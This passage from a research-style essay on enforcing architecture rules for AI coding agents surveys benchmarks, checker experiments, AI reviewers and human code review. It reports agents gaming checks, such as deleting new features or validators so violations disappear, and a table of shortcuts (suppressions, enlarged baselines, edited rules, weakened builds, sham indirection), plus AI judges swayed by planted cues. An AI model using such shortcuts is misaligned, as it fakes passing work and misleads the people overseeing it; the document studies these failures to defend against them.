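The agent solved slightly more problems with ContextCov than under either of the other conditions, and both differences are statistically significant (*p* = 0.031 and 0.046, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Most of the gain came from two projects, Django and SymPy. On the six problems from Pylint, the agent solved three with instructions alone and none with ContextCov. Overall, the checks do not seem to have made the agent worse at solving problems.

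The compliance figures are harder to trust because they come from ContextCov's own checks. The agent that did best was the only one of the three that had received feedback from those checks. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged the finished patches instead, it rated 30% of ContextCov's patches as clean, compared with 29% of those written from instructions alone. *ContextCov* attributes the similar ratings to Claude complaining about things the checks don't cover, perhaps style. That may be right, but the improvement still has no independent confirmation.

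The 50.3% for model critique is also uncertain, because the paper reports exactly the same result, 151 clean patches and 1.01 violations per patch, for the critic's own verdict on those patches. The match could be a coincidence or a copying error, so the finding that critique made compliance worse than no feedback needs to be replicated.

ContextCov's agent left violations of source rules but no architectural violations. But these tasks rarely test architecture. According to *CodeSpec* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), SWE-bench problems take about 32 lines of code on average, and a change that small seldom needs a new connection between components.

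### Newer models and planted violations

In November 2026, *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tested more recent models on violations of project rules. The study used 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects, with 31 planted defects. For example, a module in the data layer imported a web route, and a new command lacked the test that the project requires. Claude Code tried to repair each pull request five times alone and five times with findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. Each finding gave the location of the violation and the goal of the repair, but no patch.

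A separate program decided whether the defects were gone. A repair then counted only if the code also compiled and kept its new feature. The results for architecture rules in the last two columns do not include this final test:

| Model | All repairs, alone | All repairs, with checker | Architecture rules, alone | Architecture rules, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 5 of 45 | 35 of 45 |
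| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 19 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 13 of 45 | 45 of 45 |

Sonnet with the checker repaired the defect in twice as many runs as Fable, a larger model, did alone, at about a fifth of the cost. When the defect was visible in the code itself, such as a renamed function with old calls left behind, all three models repaired almost everything without help. Their main difficulty was apparently finding out what the rule was.

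The comparison is also limited because only four of the ten projects had instruction files for agents, so an agent working alone often had to guess the rules from the code. Some of the gain may come from information that a good instruction file could have supplied. ContextCov's experiment is better in this respect because even the agent without feedback had the rules in writing.

Wynter works for the company that makes the checker. The checker could detect all 31 defects, while nine free analysis tools with standard settings and no project-specific rules found only 8. So the high repair rates apply to violations of rules that a team has already encoded.

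On five further pull requests that contained no defect, the agents working alone changed the code in 66 of 75 runs. Those with the checker, which found no problems, never changed it. But the agents working alone were told to review the change and fix any problems, while those with the checker were told only to fix its findings.

A checker can also make an agent less thorough. One pull request made a function's parameter required but left four calls without it, and the checker reported only one of the four. Without the checker, Haiku repaired this defect in all five runs. With it, Haiku corrected only the reported call in four of five runs. Sonnet and Fable avoided the problem by giving the parameter a default value, which made all the old calls valid. CodeAssure now reports all four calls, but any checker that misses some dependencies could mislead an agent in the same way.

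### Checks for the connections a feature needs

Wang and colleagues' tool, CodeSpec, mainly checks that the code has the connections it needs. A language model plans how a new feature will run through the existing code, for example from a page through the business rules to the database. CodeSpec turns the plan into checks that each part exists, that the parts connect as planned and that data passes between them. These checks can detect a missing connection, which a list of prohibitions could not. Further checks test the feature's behaviour.

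With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, CodeSpec's code passed an average of 70.7% of the relevant tests on 30 feature-development tasks. The average was 66.6% without the architectural checks and 62.6% without any of the checks. Each result has a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points, so the contribution of the architectural checks alone is uncertain.

On tasks with instructions of 3,000–5,000 words, the agent passed 71.8% of the tests when given executable checks and 43.8% when given the design as text. The difference was small on shorter tasks. Wang and colleagues think agents overlook details in long texts. This fits a result by McMillan, cited by Ghimire and Damian, that agents follow instructions less well as a session goes on.

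These scores measure how well the features work. Wang and colleagues did not separately measure whether the code kept to a design that people wanted. The model also wrote the plan the checks were based on, so if it planned to have a page read the database directly, CodeSpec would require that connection.

### Do structural rules make the code worse?

Rules about structure give an agent more to get wrong. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint Decay*, had agents build the server side of the same web application many times in eight frameworks. The loosest tasks left the structure open. The strictest demanded a layered architecture, a particular database and a particular kind of library for accessing it. From the loosest to the strictest tasks, the more capable combinations of model and agent software lost an average of 30 percentage points in the share of test assertions they passed.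 (An assertion compares one result with its expected value.)

Later papers disagree about this number. Canedo cites 30 points, while Ghimire and Damian cite 27. The paper itself gives 30, as does the version that Dente and colleagues presented at a conference in October 2026. In the paper, the drop is 30 points when code that breaks a structural requirement scores zero, and 28 without this penalty.

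Layering caused little of the drop. By itself, the layered architecture lowered the score by 9.1 points, while a requirement to use the PostgreSQL database lowered it by 19.3. Among 194 failed runs by the model Qwen3-Coder-Next, 71% had logic errors such as faulty database queries, and only 1% failed mainly because they violated a constraint. The model usually produced the required structure but made mistakes within it. The models in the study date from 2025 and early 2026, so current ones may lose fewer points.

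By contrast, *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that when agents changed existing projects, adding engineering constraints hardly affected how many tasks they completed. The average change was 0.7 points in the main comparison. But the agents often failed to follow the constraints. Claude Opus 4.8, the best performer, missed at least one item on the checklist in 81% of tasks. The constraints covered more than architecture, and missing one item out of many may be a minor fault, but a team that looked only at completed tasks would not have noticed these failures.

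### Erosion over many changes

Single tasks also don't show what happens when an agent keeps building on its own code. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) gave agents a series of changes to make to the same program. Structural erosion, a metric calculated from the code and not a count of broken rules, rose in 77% of the runs. By this metric, the agents' code was twice as eroded as the code of 473 Python projects used for comparison. Better prompts lowered the initial erosion by up to 62%, but the code still got worse with further changes.

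Studies of real projects have so far found milder problems than a benchmark where agents work alone. The Java projects that adopted agents had no more structural flaws than before, and new violations of import rules were rare in Ghimire and Damian's comparison of commits. People in these projects still review and repair some of the agents' work, which may explain part of the difference.

The starting design probably matters too. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) used eleven structural metrics to compare how agents changed two architectures under four sets of instructions. The instructions altered the structure of one architecture and left the other much the same. When the study applied *SlopCodeBench*'s erosion measure to the same runs, the estimates were in the opposite direction to its main results, so a claim that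 agents erode code depends on the metric.

Unlike a prompt at the start, a check that rejects any worsening of a metric acts on every change. It might slow the decline that *SlopCodeBench* found, but the agent could keep the metric from worsening without improving the design.

### Green without a repair

An agent can remove a violation from new code by deleting the code. In Wynter's experiment, Fable working alone deleted or emptied a newly added file, or otherwise undid the new feature, in 44 of 125 runs. Sonnet did so in 31 and Haiku in 13. A test that checked only whether the defects were gone would have given Fable a success rate of 80%, although it properly repaired the code in only 45% of runs.

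CodeAssure has a check for deleted files. With this check off, Haiku agents removed the feature in 19 runs, Sonnet agents in 29 and Fable agents in 17, even though they received all the checker's other findings. With it on, the numbers fell to 7, 2 and 0. Real repairs increased by most of that difference, and Sonnet's overall repair rate rose from 70% to 90%.

The special check covered only whole files. In two Python pull requests, the planted defect was an import needed by a validator, a function that tests incoming data. Some agents deleted the validator and left the rest of the file in place. That removed the import, so the code passed the layering rule, but it no longer tested the data. This happened in 21 of the 202 Python repairs that the scoring program accepted across all the workflows.

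An agent can also keep the feature and still avoid the repair. Suppose an agent adds a page called `web/refunds` to the shop, and the page reads payments directly from `storage/billing`. The strict layering rule fails. Any of the following changes would make the check pass:

| Shortcut | What the agent changes | Visible trace |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | marks the import as an exception | one more exception |
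| Enlarged baseline | stores the new violation with the old ones | a longer baseline |
| Edited rule | adds `web` to the layers that may use `storage` | a changed rule |
| Weakened build | lets the build continue when the checker fails | a changed build script |
| Needless indirection | passes the same data through `service` | none outside the ordinary code |

An agent can raise a metric's threshold, just as it can edit a rule. If the new page pushes a module over its limit of twenty dependencies, the agent can change the limit to twenty-five.

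Some of these changes have good uses, which makes the bad ones harder to spot. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes an agent's pull request that failed to build because the linter was incompatible with a newer version of Go. A later revision updated the linter, but also reduced the set of checks and let the build continue when linting failed. The incompatibility was real, so a reviewer could easily have accepted the whole revision as maintenance.

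Suppressing a warning is also legitimate when the warning is false, but the scope of the suppression matters. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) presents an agent that classifies warnings from the analysis tool SonarQube and repairs or suppresses them. In Java, a special comment suppresses every warning on one line, while an annotation can suppress one rule throughout a method or class. The agent is instructed to prefer the comment, because an annotation on a whole class could hide warnings about code added later.

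Needless indirection is the hardest shortcut to detect. In the shop, it could take a single line:

```
// in service/billing
export const getPaymentRow = id => storage.getPaymentRow(id)
```

The page now imports `service/billing`, as the rule requires. But it still receives a raw database row and relies on its column names, so a change to the table will break the page as before. A proper function would return only what the page needs, in a form that doesn't depend on the table, but the import graph would be the same.

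Wynter measured how often agents delete features, but there seem to be no comparable counts for the shortcuts in the table. The experiment could not count rule edits, because the agents had only read access to the rule files.

*Building to the Test* (2026) raises a more general problem. If an agent can run its checker during development, a passing score does not show that it built what somebody asked for. Yet running the checker during development also helped agents in the ContextCov and CodeAssure experiments. A team can keep a few extra tests that the agent never sees, such as one that changes a column name in the payments table and then opens the refunds page. These tests can't guide the agent, but they give better evidence of whether it built what was asked for.

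### Protecting the rules and counting the exceptions

Shortcuts that change a rule, a baseline or a build script are fairly easy to block. The agent's account should need a person's approval to merge changes to those files. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a refund feature that must not modify the company's ledger module, and suggests enforcing this with an ownership check in the build. The same kind of check can protect the architecture rules. The final run should also use a protected copy of the checker and its settings, because an agent may have changed the copy in its own workspace.

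OpenAI's team appears to have less separation between its agents and the checks on them. The agents write the linters and the build configuration, and they often merge their own pull requests. Since human review is optional, an agent could loosen a linter without human approval, unless the team has safeguards that Lopopolo does not mention.

Agents also need a way to request exceptions. About one in six of the apparent violations in ContextCov's sample was a false alarm. An agent that can neither dispute nor ignore a false alarm has to change correct code or find a way around the rule. *ContextCov* suggests that an agent can propose a correction to a badly worded instruction. Each request should name the rule, the file and the reason, and somebody should approve it separately from the feature. Otherwise a reviewer could miss the exception, which may be one line in a pull request of several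 hundred. Approval takes time, and a person who receives fifty requests a day will probably stop reading them carefully. A rule that produces many requests may need rewriting.

Regular reports can show exceptions that build up slowly. The simplest way to produce one is to run the checker a second time with the baseline and all suppressions turned off. When the shop adopted strict layering, the ordinary run reported no violations and this full run reported two. If the full run reports five a few months later, the code has moved away from the intended architecture even though every build passed. The report should list exceptions by rule, because five exceptions to one rule mean something different from one exception to each of five rules.

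It should also show how much code each rule covers. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark with checks for 823 mandatory project rules, counts a rule as inapplicable when the agent's work contains nothing for it to test, so the agent gets no credit for following it. A team can likewise separate rules that passed from rules that had nothing to test. If a rule about `web` covered forty files last month and covers none now, somebody has probably renamed the folder or moved the pages somewhere the rule doesn't cover.

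Catching deleted features requires separate checks. Wynter recommends extending the check for missing files to missing functions and validators. Functional tests also help if they predate the agent's repair and the agent cannot edit them.

None of these measures would catch `getPaymentRow`. The function changes no rule, adds no exception and keeps the refunds page working. A program could search for functions that only forward a call, but some of them are useful, for example as a fixed interface in front of a module the team plans to replace. Only someone who reads the function and knows why the team separated the pages from the database can tell whether it is useful.

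## Can an AI reviewer judge what the rules leave out?

A language model can read `getPaymentRow`, the refunds page that calls it, and a note explaining why the team separated pages from the database. It could warn that the page still depends on the layout of the payments table, a dependency no import rule would detect. Thoughtworks and GitHub already use models in roughly this way. It is less clear how much a team can rely on the warnings, or on their absence.

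### From a principle to a verdict

InfoQ calls a check of this kind an agentic fitness function. An AI judge applies written criteria to a limited set of evidence and returns a verdict in a fixed format. Ordinary checks run first and can still block a change, so the judge deals only with what they can't decide. For the shop's refunds page, the procedure might go like this:

1. The team writes down one principle, for example that pages must not depend on how the database stores its data. It adds criteria, such as "renaming a column would not require a change to the page".
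2. A program collects the evidence: the changed lines, the decision record that explains the layers, the nearby part of the dependency graph and the results of the ordinary checks.
3. The judge returns a score, its confidence, the criteria the change breaks, the evidence for each and a suggested repair.
4. The pull request shows the verdict as a warning. The team lets it block changes only after testing the judge on past cases.
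5. A person decides if the judge's confidence is low, if two judges disagree or if a mistake would affect much of the system.

InfoQ's sample verdict concerns an online checkout whose public messages expose internal payment data. It has a score of 0.68 and a confidence of 0.74, and leads to a warning. It also includes a proposed ban on internal payment types in public messages, which an ordinary program could enforce from then on. The shop's team could similarly forbid functions in `service` from returning raw database rows, provided the rows have their own type, and each such rule would leave less for the AI reviewer to judge.

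InfoQ suggests testing the judge on 20 to 50 past changes that architects have classified as acceptable, risky or unacceptable. That is enough to expose a useless judge, but too few to measure precisely how good a judge is. If ten of the changes were unacceptable and the judge caught nine, the 95% interval for its true detection rate would run from about 60% to 98%.

InfoQ also proposes a judge that looks for outdated decisions. A decision record might allow two services to call each other directly because traffic is low. The judge would compare that assumption with current traffic and prompt the architects to reconsider, whereas a conformance check would keep enforcing the old decision.

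The InfoQ article, the final project of a course for architects, describes a small working implementation but gives no results. Thoughtworks draws on its teams' experience of combining tools such as ArchUnit with models that look for violations of meaning as well as structure. The first scans could produce so many violations that the teams had to sort and prioritise them, partly with a model's help. The models also helped with repairs, and Thoughtworks advises keeping these small and verifying separately that each one improves the system. In April 2026 it listed the technique under "Assess", its category for ideas worth exploring.

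The format of a verdict also matters, because "no violations" can mean that nothing was checked. GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) describes Architecture Guardian, an agent that inspects the previous day's changes every weekday and opens an issue if it finds a problem. Its run on 1 June ended with the verdict "no violations", which GitHub presents as confirmation that the boundaries held. But the agent's summary lists 0 files analysed. Perhaps no relevant file had changed, or perhaps the agent failed to fetch the changes. Either way, the run confirmed nothing about the code. An ordinary program could also do this agent's checks, which cover file length, function length, number of exports and import cycles.

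### Three kinds of feedback on one application

Böckeler (2026), in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, compared import rules, coupling data and an AI code review on one application, an internal dashboard showing activity in a company's chat spaces. She had coding agents rebuild it from scratch with almost no written guidance on code quality, to see how well they would do with feedback alone.

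About halfway through, when the folders had become somewhat haphazard, Böckeler worked out a layered structure with the agent and had it write the rules for dependency-cruiser. The error messages restated all the layers. The rules helped the agent clean up the folders. It broke the rules a handful of times afterwards and corrected itself when the checker reported the violation. Böckeler also needed a rule against files outside the known folders. She found the rules a useful replacement for a written description of the structure, but they could cover only imports, file names and folders.

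Next, a custom program counted the imports and calls into and out of each file, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a report based on these counts. Two of its main findings were false alarms about a factory that creates and connects the application's components and a data schema that the web pages and the server share. Both need many connections to serve their purpose. Only one finding seemed worth investigating, an index file that exposed everything in one folder to the rest of the program.

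Finally, the same model read the code itself, using a published set of prompts about modularity. This time it recognised that the factory and the schema were deliberate. It also found several real problems:

- A change to the way users pick a date range had required edits to more than 40 files. Böckeler had noticed this at the time, and the review explained it. The program passed the chat space and the dates separately through every level. An object that combined them already existed, but only some of the code used it.
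- The factory contained authentication code, which switched to mock data if the user had not logged in. A developer adding a new route could easily overlook it there. Like the discount calculation in the shop's admin page, it was a responsibility in the wrong place.
- The three server routes were almost identical, and one of three pages had its own version of code that the other two shared.

Böckeler then repeated the review, this time giving the model access to the coupling counts. The counts mostly confirmed what the model had found by reading. But the model also found a problem it had missed the first time, so a single review that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code has no problems.

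The code review was clearly more useful than the report on the counts, but the experiment can't show why, because the model had both better prompts and access to the code. Böckeler thinks either could explain the difference. She also judged the findings herself. Nobody had a full list of the application's flaws, so the share the review missed is unknown. The 40-file change is the strongest evidence because it happened before the review and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the design.

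The agent's judgment was less reliable when it had to decide on exceptions. Böckeler's linter limited the complexity of each function, measured by the number of possible paths through it. She let the agent raise such limits slightly if it considered a rewrite unnecessary. It often raised the complexity limit, yet suggested good rewrites when she pressed it. She later discovered that this was the only limit without an instruction to treat increases as a rare exception. That omission was probably enough to make the check ineffective. She still found the list of exceptions a good place to start her own review.

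### Decisions that the code can and cannot settle

Böckeler's results come from one person's experience, whereas Su and colleagues measured how often models judge architecture decisions correctly. Their 980 decision records contained 1,317 decisions that teams had accepted or proposed. For each decision, a small reasoning model, Marco-o1, received the record and five matching code excerpts. It had to answer whether the code followed the decision, broke it, or was not enough on its own to tell. Three other small models then assessed the answer.

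Human experts checked 305 of the decisions. Marco-o1 was right about 91% of them, and the other models about 83 to 90%. Always answering "followed" would have been right 59% of the time. The rates that Su and colleagues report for each answer are enough to reconstruct Marco-o1's results in full:

| Experts' answer | Decisions | Model: followed | Model: broken | Model: code can't settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
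| Followed | 179 | 179 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken | 65 | 5 | 57 | 3 |
| Code can't settle it | 61 | 15 | 4 | 42 |

Marco-o1 found 57 of the 65 violations and never reported one where the experts thought the code followed the decision. Its most common mistake was to approve decisions that nobody could verify from the code, such as those about costs or how people work together. It did this for 15 decisions, and a team that saw only the verdicts would believe that someone had checked them.

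On 92 of the 305 decisions, at least one of the four models was wrong. Of these, 39 concerned deployment and infrastructure, 24 general principles or intentions, and 16 the interaction between modules. A dependency checker can't handle most general principles either, so the models made mistakes on some of the decisions where a team would need them most. Su and colleagues don't report how many decisions of each type they tested, so these counts can't be turned into error rates.

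The accuracy figures also cover less than they seem to, because the experts worked from the same input as the models, including the five excerpts. If the excerpts left out the decisive file, the experts and the models could agree on an answer that was wrong for the project as a whole.

### General reviewers and project rules

In Su and colleagues' study, the models had the decision in front of them. Many commercial reviewers start without it. As part of the November 2026 experiment with planted violations, Wynter also tested GitHub Copilot's code review in its default configuration. Copilot could read the whole repository, including any instruction files from the maintainers, but had no review instructions written for the project. A coding agent then received its comments and tried to repair the defects. These are the shares of runs with a working repair:

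| Coding agent | Alone | With Copilot's review | With the rule checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 32% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 46% | 90% |

Copilot's review made no significant difference to either model. Most of its comments were about general code quality, although at least one identified a layering problem by its effects on the design. Even when the pull request had no defect, the agents changed the code in 24 of 30 runs after reading the comments.

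The result shows that general review is a poor way to enforce a project's own rules. Wynter did not test how Copilot would do with those rules in its instructions. Having the rules may not be enough, since the critic in the *ContextCov* experiment had written rules and its feedback did not raise measured compliance.

AI reviewers also report problems that don't exist. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes systematic overcorrection by models that judge whether code meets its requirements. Even a low rate of false alarms becomes a burden when violations are rare. Ghimire and Damian found that about 2 in 1,000 commits added a violation of an import rule. Suppose violations of some broader principle are equally rare, and a reviewer catches all of them but also objects to 1% of the sound commits. In 1,000 commits, it would raise 2 correct alarms and about 10 false ones. If those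 alarms blocked the changes, most of the agents' repairs would be to code that was fine. This is a good reason to start with warnings, although somebody would then have to read them.

Specific criteria probably help an AI reviewer. *RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on open-ended questions about the architecture of real projects, taken from GitHub discussions. The answers were clear, but less often correct when checked against the evidence. Models also tended to propose new code before analysing the existing structure. Grading became more reliable when the researchers replaced a single overall score with a checklist of small facts that a judge could verify one by one. The same approach would suit a review of the refunds page, where "the page refers to three column names" is easier to verify than "separation of layers: 6 out of 10".

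### Second runs and second judges

If one review misses problems, a team can run another. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 documents and code modules that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with 150 planted errors. When the same model reviewed a document twice in separate sessions, an average of 52% of the findings appeared in both reviews. Between Claude and models from other companies, the overlap was 37 to 46%.

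One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. The mixed pair may have found more because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, rather than because the second model came from another company. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Both pairs missed more than two fifths of the errors.

The study is only indirect evidence about architecture. Two thirds of the material was tutorials and presentation scripts, and the planted errors were mostly things like wrong facts, contradictions and missing functions. Song worked alone, had no raw output for Claude's reviews, and excluded one set of those reviews because its origin was uncertain.

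Two judges can also read the same evidence differently, as the two in Canedo's experiment often did. Because such disagreements often indicate a real trade-off, InfoQ recommends passing them to a person instead of averaging the scores.

Agreement between models is harder to interpret. The four models in Su and colleagues' study agreed substantially (a kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). However, the three that assessed Marco-o1's answers had seen both the answers and the reasoning behind them, which may have influenced their judgments. Marco-o1 and Qwen3, both made by Alibaba, agreed most closely. A second judge is more informative if it comes from a different developer and gives its verdict before seeing the first judge's.

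Irrelevant details can sway a judge too. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) tested models that had to choose the better of two pieces of code. When the first option included a cue such as an appeal to authority, the models chose it more often, even if the second was correct. The effects were usually larger on difficult cases. A coding agent normally writes its own pull request description, and a sentence such as "this follows the approved design" could have the same effect. InfoQ therefore advises that the judge treat comments and descriptions as evidence and ignore any instructions in them.

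### When the author and the reviewer are similar models

An AI reviewer may also favour work that resembles its own. In code review, it might approve a poor structure because it would have chosen the same one.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI models favor their own output. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models resisted corrections to their own drafts when a program had verified that the corrections were right, and found little or no resistance. According to the paper, self-preference is clearest when a model scores the quality of free-form text. *Bias in the Loop* also found that it varied from task to task. Neither study tested architectural review, but judging whether a boundary makes sense is closer to scoring an essay than to accepting a verified correction.

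More capable models will probably avoid some of the errors that Su and colleagues found. In 17 of the 92 cases, the models lacked technical knowledge, for example about versions or deployment tools. The models were small even when the study appeared, and current ones know more and can search a repository instead of relying on five excerpts. The most common cause of error was misreading complicated decisions, which current models should also do less often. Progress on open-ended judgment seems slower. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that leading models did better on clearly defined tasks at the research group Epoch AI, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later tested six models on the group's work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees.

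Greater capability doesn't necessarily make a reviewer more independent. Yang, Hu and colleagues' *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) studied 20 models and found that more advanced ones were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more biased, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). Song notes that in the comparison of over 350 models that Ghimire and Damian cite, the larger and more accurate models made more similar mistakes. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two better models may therefore miss fewer problems in total, but the problems they do miss are more likely to be the same.

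A team needs evidence from outside the models to find those shared mistakes. It can plant violations like `getPaymentRow` in realistic pull requests and count how many the reviewer reports. It can also ask the reviewer for predictions that a program can test, such as whether renaming a column in the payments table will break the refunds page. Version history provides evidence over a longer period. If small changes to the date range keep requiring edits to 40 files, the design has a problem even if the reviewer found none.

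However capable the reviewer is, somebody has to tell it about plans that aren't in the repository, such as the shop's possible expansion to Japan.

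## What do people find by reading the design themselves?

Human reviewers often approve large structural changes without mentioning the structure. In *The Impact of Code Review on Architectural Changes*, Paixao, Krinke and colleagues (2021) calculated architectural metrics for 18,400 code reviews in seven open-source systems. The metrics changed in 4,171 reviews, and changed significantly in 731. The researchers read all 731 and found that developers had discussed the effect on the system's structure in only 31% of them. In an earlier analysis of four systems, *Are Developers Aware of the Architectural Impact of Their Changes?*, Paixao, Krinke and colleagues (2017) found such discussion in 38% of 338 significant changes. Developers also tended to be more aware of the effect when a change improved the structure than when it harmed it.

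A reviewer who writes nothing about the structure may have noticed the change and accepted it. But a program picked out all 731 changes from the metrics alone, so a metric is probably the more reliable way to notice structural changes. Discussion did seem to help. Developers addressed the architectural feedback in 73% of cases, and the merged code tended to improve the architecture more when it had been discussed in review.

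### Which findings could a check have made?

Li, Soliman and colleagues (2022), in *Symptoms of Architecture Erosion in Code Reviews*, studied five years of reviews in Nova and Neutron, two large Python projects from the OpenStack cloud platform. They searched about 309,000 comments for words such as "violation", "circular" and "duplicated", read the 20,211 matches and a random 1,063 of the other comments, and found 472 discussions of erosion. They did not record whether a tool could have found each problem, but their definitions allow a rough sorting:

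| What could have found the problem | Symptoms, with number of discussions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A dependency rule or cycle check | architectural violation (75), cyclic dependency (56), unwanted dependency (24) | 155 |
| Another kind of check, with extra work | duplicate functionality (73), obsolete functionality (39), unused interface (17) | 129 |
| A judgement about the design | anti-pattern (36), design defect (28), overloaded component (26), ambiguous interface (15), architectural inconsistency (10) | 115 |
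| Unclear from the published categories | various | 73 |

Dependency rules and cycle checks could have caught at most about 155 of the problems. A cycle check would find the 56 cycles, but the other 99 problems need a written rule that a program can test, and reviewers use the term "layering violation" loosely. One reviewer proposed fixing such a violation by calling `instance.get_flavor('old')`, which suggests that the problem was how the code got its data rather than what it imported. So the checks would have caught between 12% and 33% of what these reviewers found.

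Some of the findings that need judgement are doubts about the existing design. One reviewer called a module overloaded and wanted to remove as many of its responsibilities as possible. Another found an interface confusing and asked for thorough documentation but did not want to hold up the change, a kind of doubt that a pass-or-fail rule cannot express.

Developers fixed the problem in 312 of the 361 changes they later merged and left it unfixed in the other 49. The paper's higher figure, 89.6% of problems addressed, also counts 111 changes that developers abandoned. Of those 111, 79 had failed automated tests, so developers may have abandoned them for reasons other than the design.

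Reviewers rarely comment on architectural erosion. The random sample of 1,063 comments without the keywords contained 7 that mentioned it. If that rate holds for all comments without the keywords, the keyword search missed about 1,900, and roughly 0.8% of all comments mention erosion.

Dependency rules would cover a much smaller share of the violations in a later data set. *Warnings* (Li, Liang and Avgeriou, 2023) reports 606 comments about architectural violations in Nova, Neutron and two C++ projects. Only 33 concerned architecture patterns such as layers, which dependency rules often cover. Another 118 concerned predefined rules, constraints, database design or interface specifications, many of which a team could probably check with extra work. The remaining 455, or 75%, mostly need judgement. They include 205 structural inconsistencies, such as a class that implements a method differently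 from all its sibling classes, and 92 departures from earlier design decisions.

Even this sorting is uncertain for borderline comments. One of those 92 comments came from a developer who avoided an import from `nova` because the file was eventually supposed to use nothing from there. A dependency rule could have enforced that plan if somebody had written it down. The two studies also used different search terms, which partly explains why their shares differ so much. Neither can include the problems that reviewers missed.

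### Reviews of agents' code

People may read agents' code less closely than these reviewers read their colleagues' code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular GitHub projects received no review. Of the rest, AI tools alone reviewed 59% and people alone reviewed 10%.

Part of that pattern comes from differences between projects. In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the humans'. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with less than 2% on humans' pull requests. The other comments range from detailed criticism to "lgtm" (looks good to me), so even these figures overstate how much design people read.

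Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the usual rate for human pull requests. In 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent; the comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agents' code gets independent review more or less often than human code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

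When people do review agents' code, they seem to work a little harder on it than on human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review. Much of the effort goes into checking whether the code works. In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026), 38.5% of 19,007 comments are about functional correctness and feature logic.

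Some review comments draw on knowledge of the rest of the system. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, used a program to find comments that name existing code outside the change. In one, a reviewer pointed out that batch evaluations usually use a different function, which was in a file the agent had not touched. The program found such references in 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, but the true share is probably higher because it misses many of them. The odds that a comment contained one rose by 35% with every tenfold increase in the number of code files. Human pull requests showed a similar pattern, so the need for this knowledge does not seem to be specific to agents. Reviewers need this kind of knowledge to spot duplicate functionality.

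*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that none of this justifies reading every change. It says reviewers mostly comment on surface defects and style, so teams should protect the architecture through design documents, decision records and dedicated architecture reviews. The 31% found by Paixao and colleagues supports its criticism of code review. But architecture reviews need people who know how the system is built, and reading changes is one way they learn this.

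### The theory of a program

Naur (1985) argues in *Programming as Theory Building* that the main purpose of programming is for programmers to build a theory of how the program solves the problem at hand, and that the program text is secondary. A team that has the theory can control changes to the program. When that team breaks up, the program dies in Naur's sense, even if it keeps running and giving useful results. This becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. To revive the program, a new team has to rebuild the theory.

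Naur described knowledge that a team once had and then lost. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) extends his argument to generated code, for which nobody may ever have formed a theory.

Practitioners say the loss of understanding shows up during incidents and changes. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, mostly articles by software developers. These sources describe systems that work and pass their tests until something breaks, and then a repair that would have taken ten minutes takes hours of investigation. Some developers avoid parts of the code they no longer trust. The sources report experience and opinion rather than measurements, and many respond to the same influential blog post.

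Experiments do show that people learn less about code they haven't written. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and developers write one short Java method by themselves and another with a chat model. The researchers then planted errors in both methods, and in a third that the participants had never seen, and asked them to find the errors:

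| | Self-written | Written with the model | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The last column is the closest match for a person opening a codebase written entirely by agents. The gap between the first two columns is small by comparison. Using the model saved about ten minutes of programming and added only half a minute to the search for errors. Some participants expected the difference to grow with larger tasks, but the experiment examined single methods minutes after participants had finished them.

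Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, found a larger effect when an agent edited the code directly. They had 54 computer science students build a browser game with an agent or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent produced more accurate games in less time, but did much worse on questions about what their own code contained and how it behaved. When they then had to extend the game without the agent, most of their advantage disappeared. Students who pasted in their prompts or accepted edits automatically tended to understand the least.

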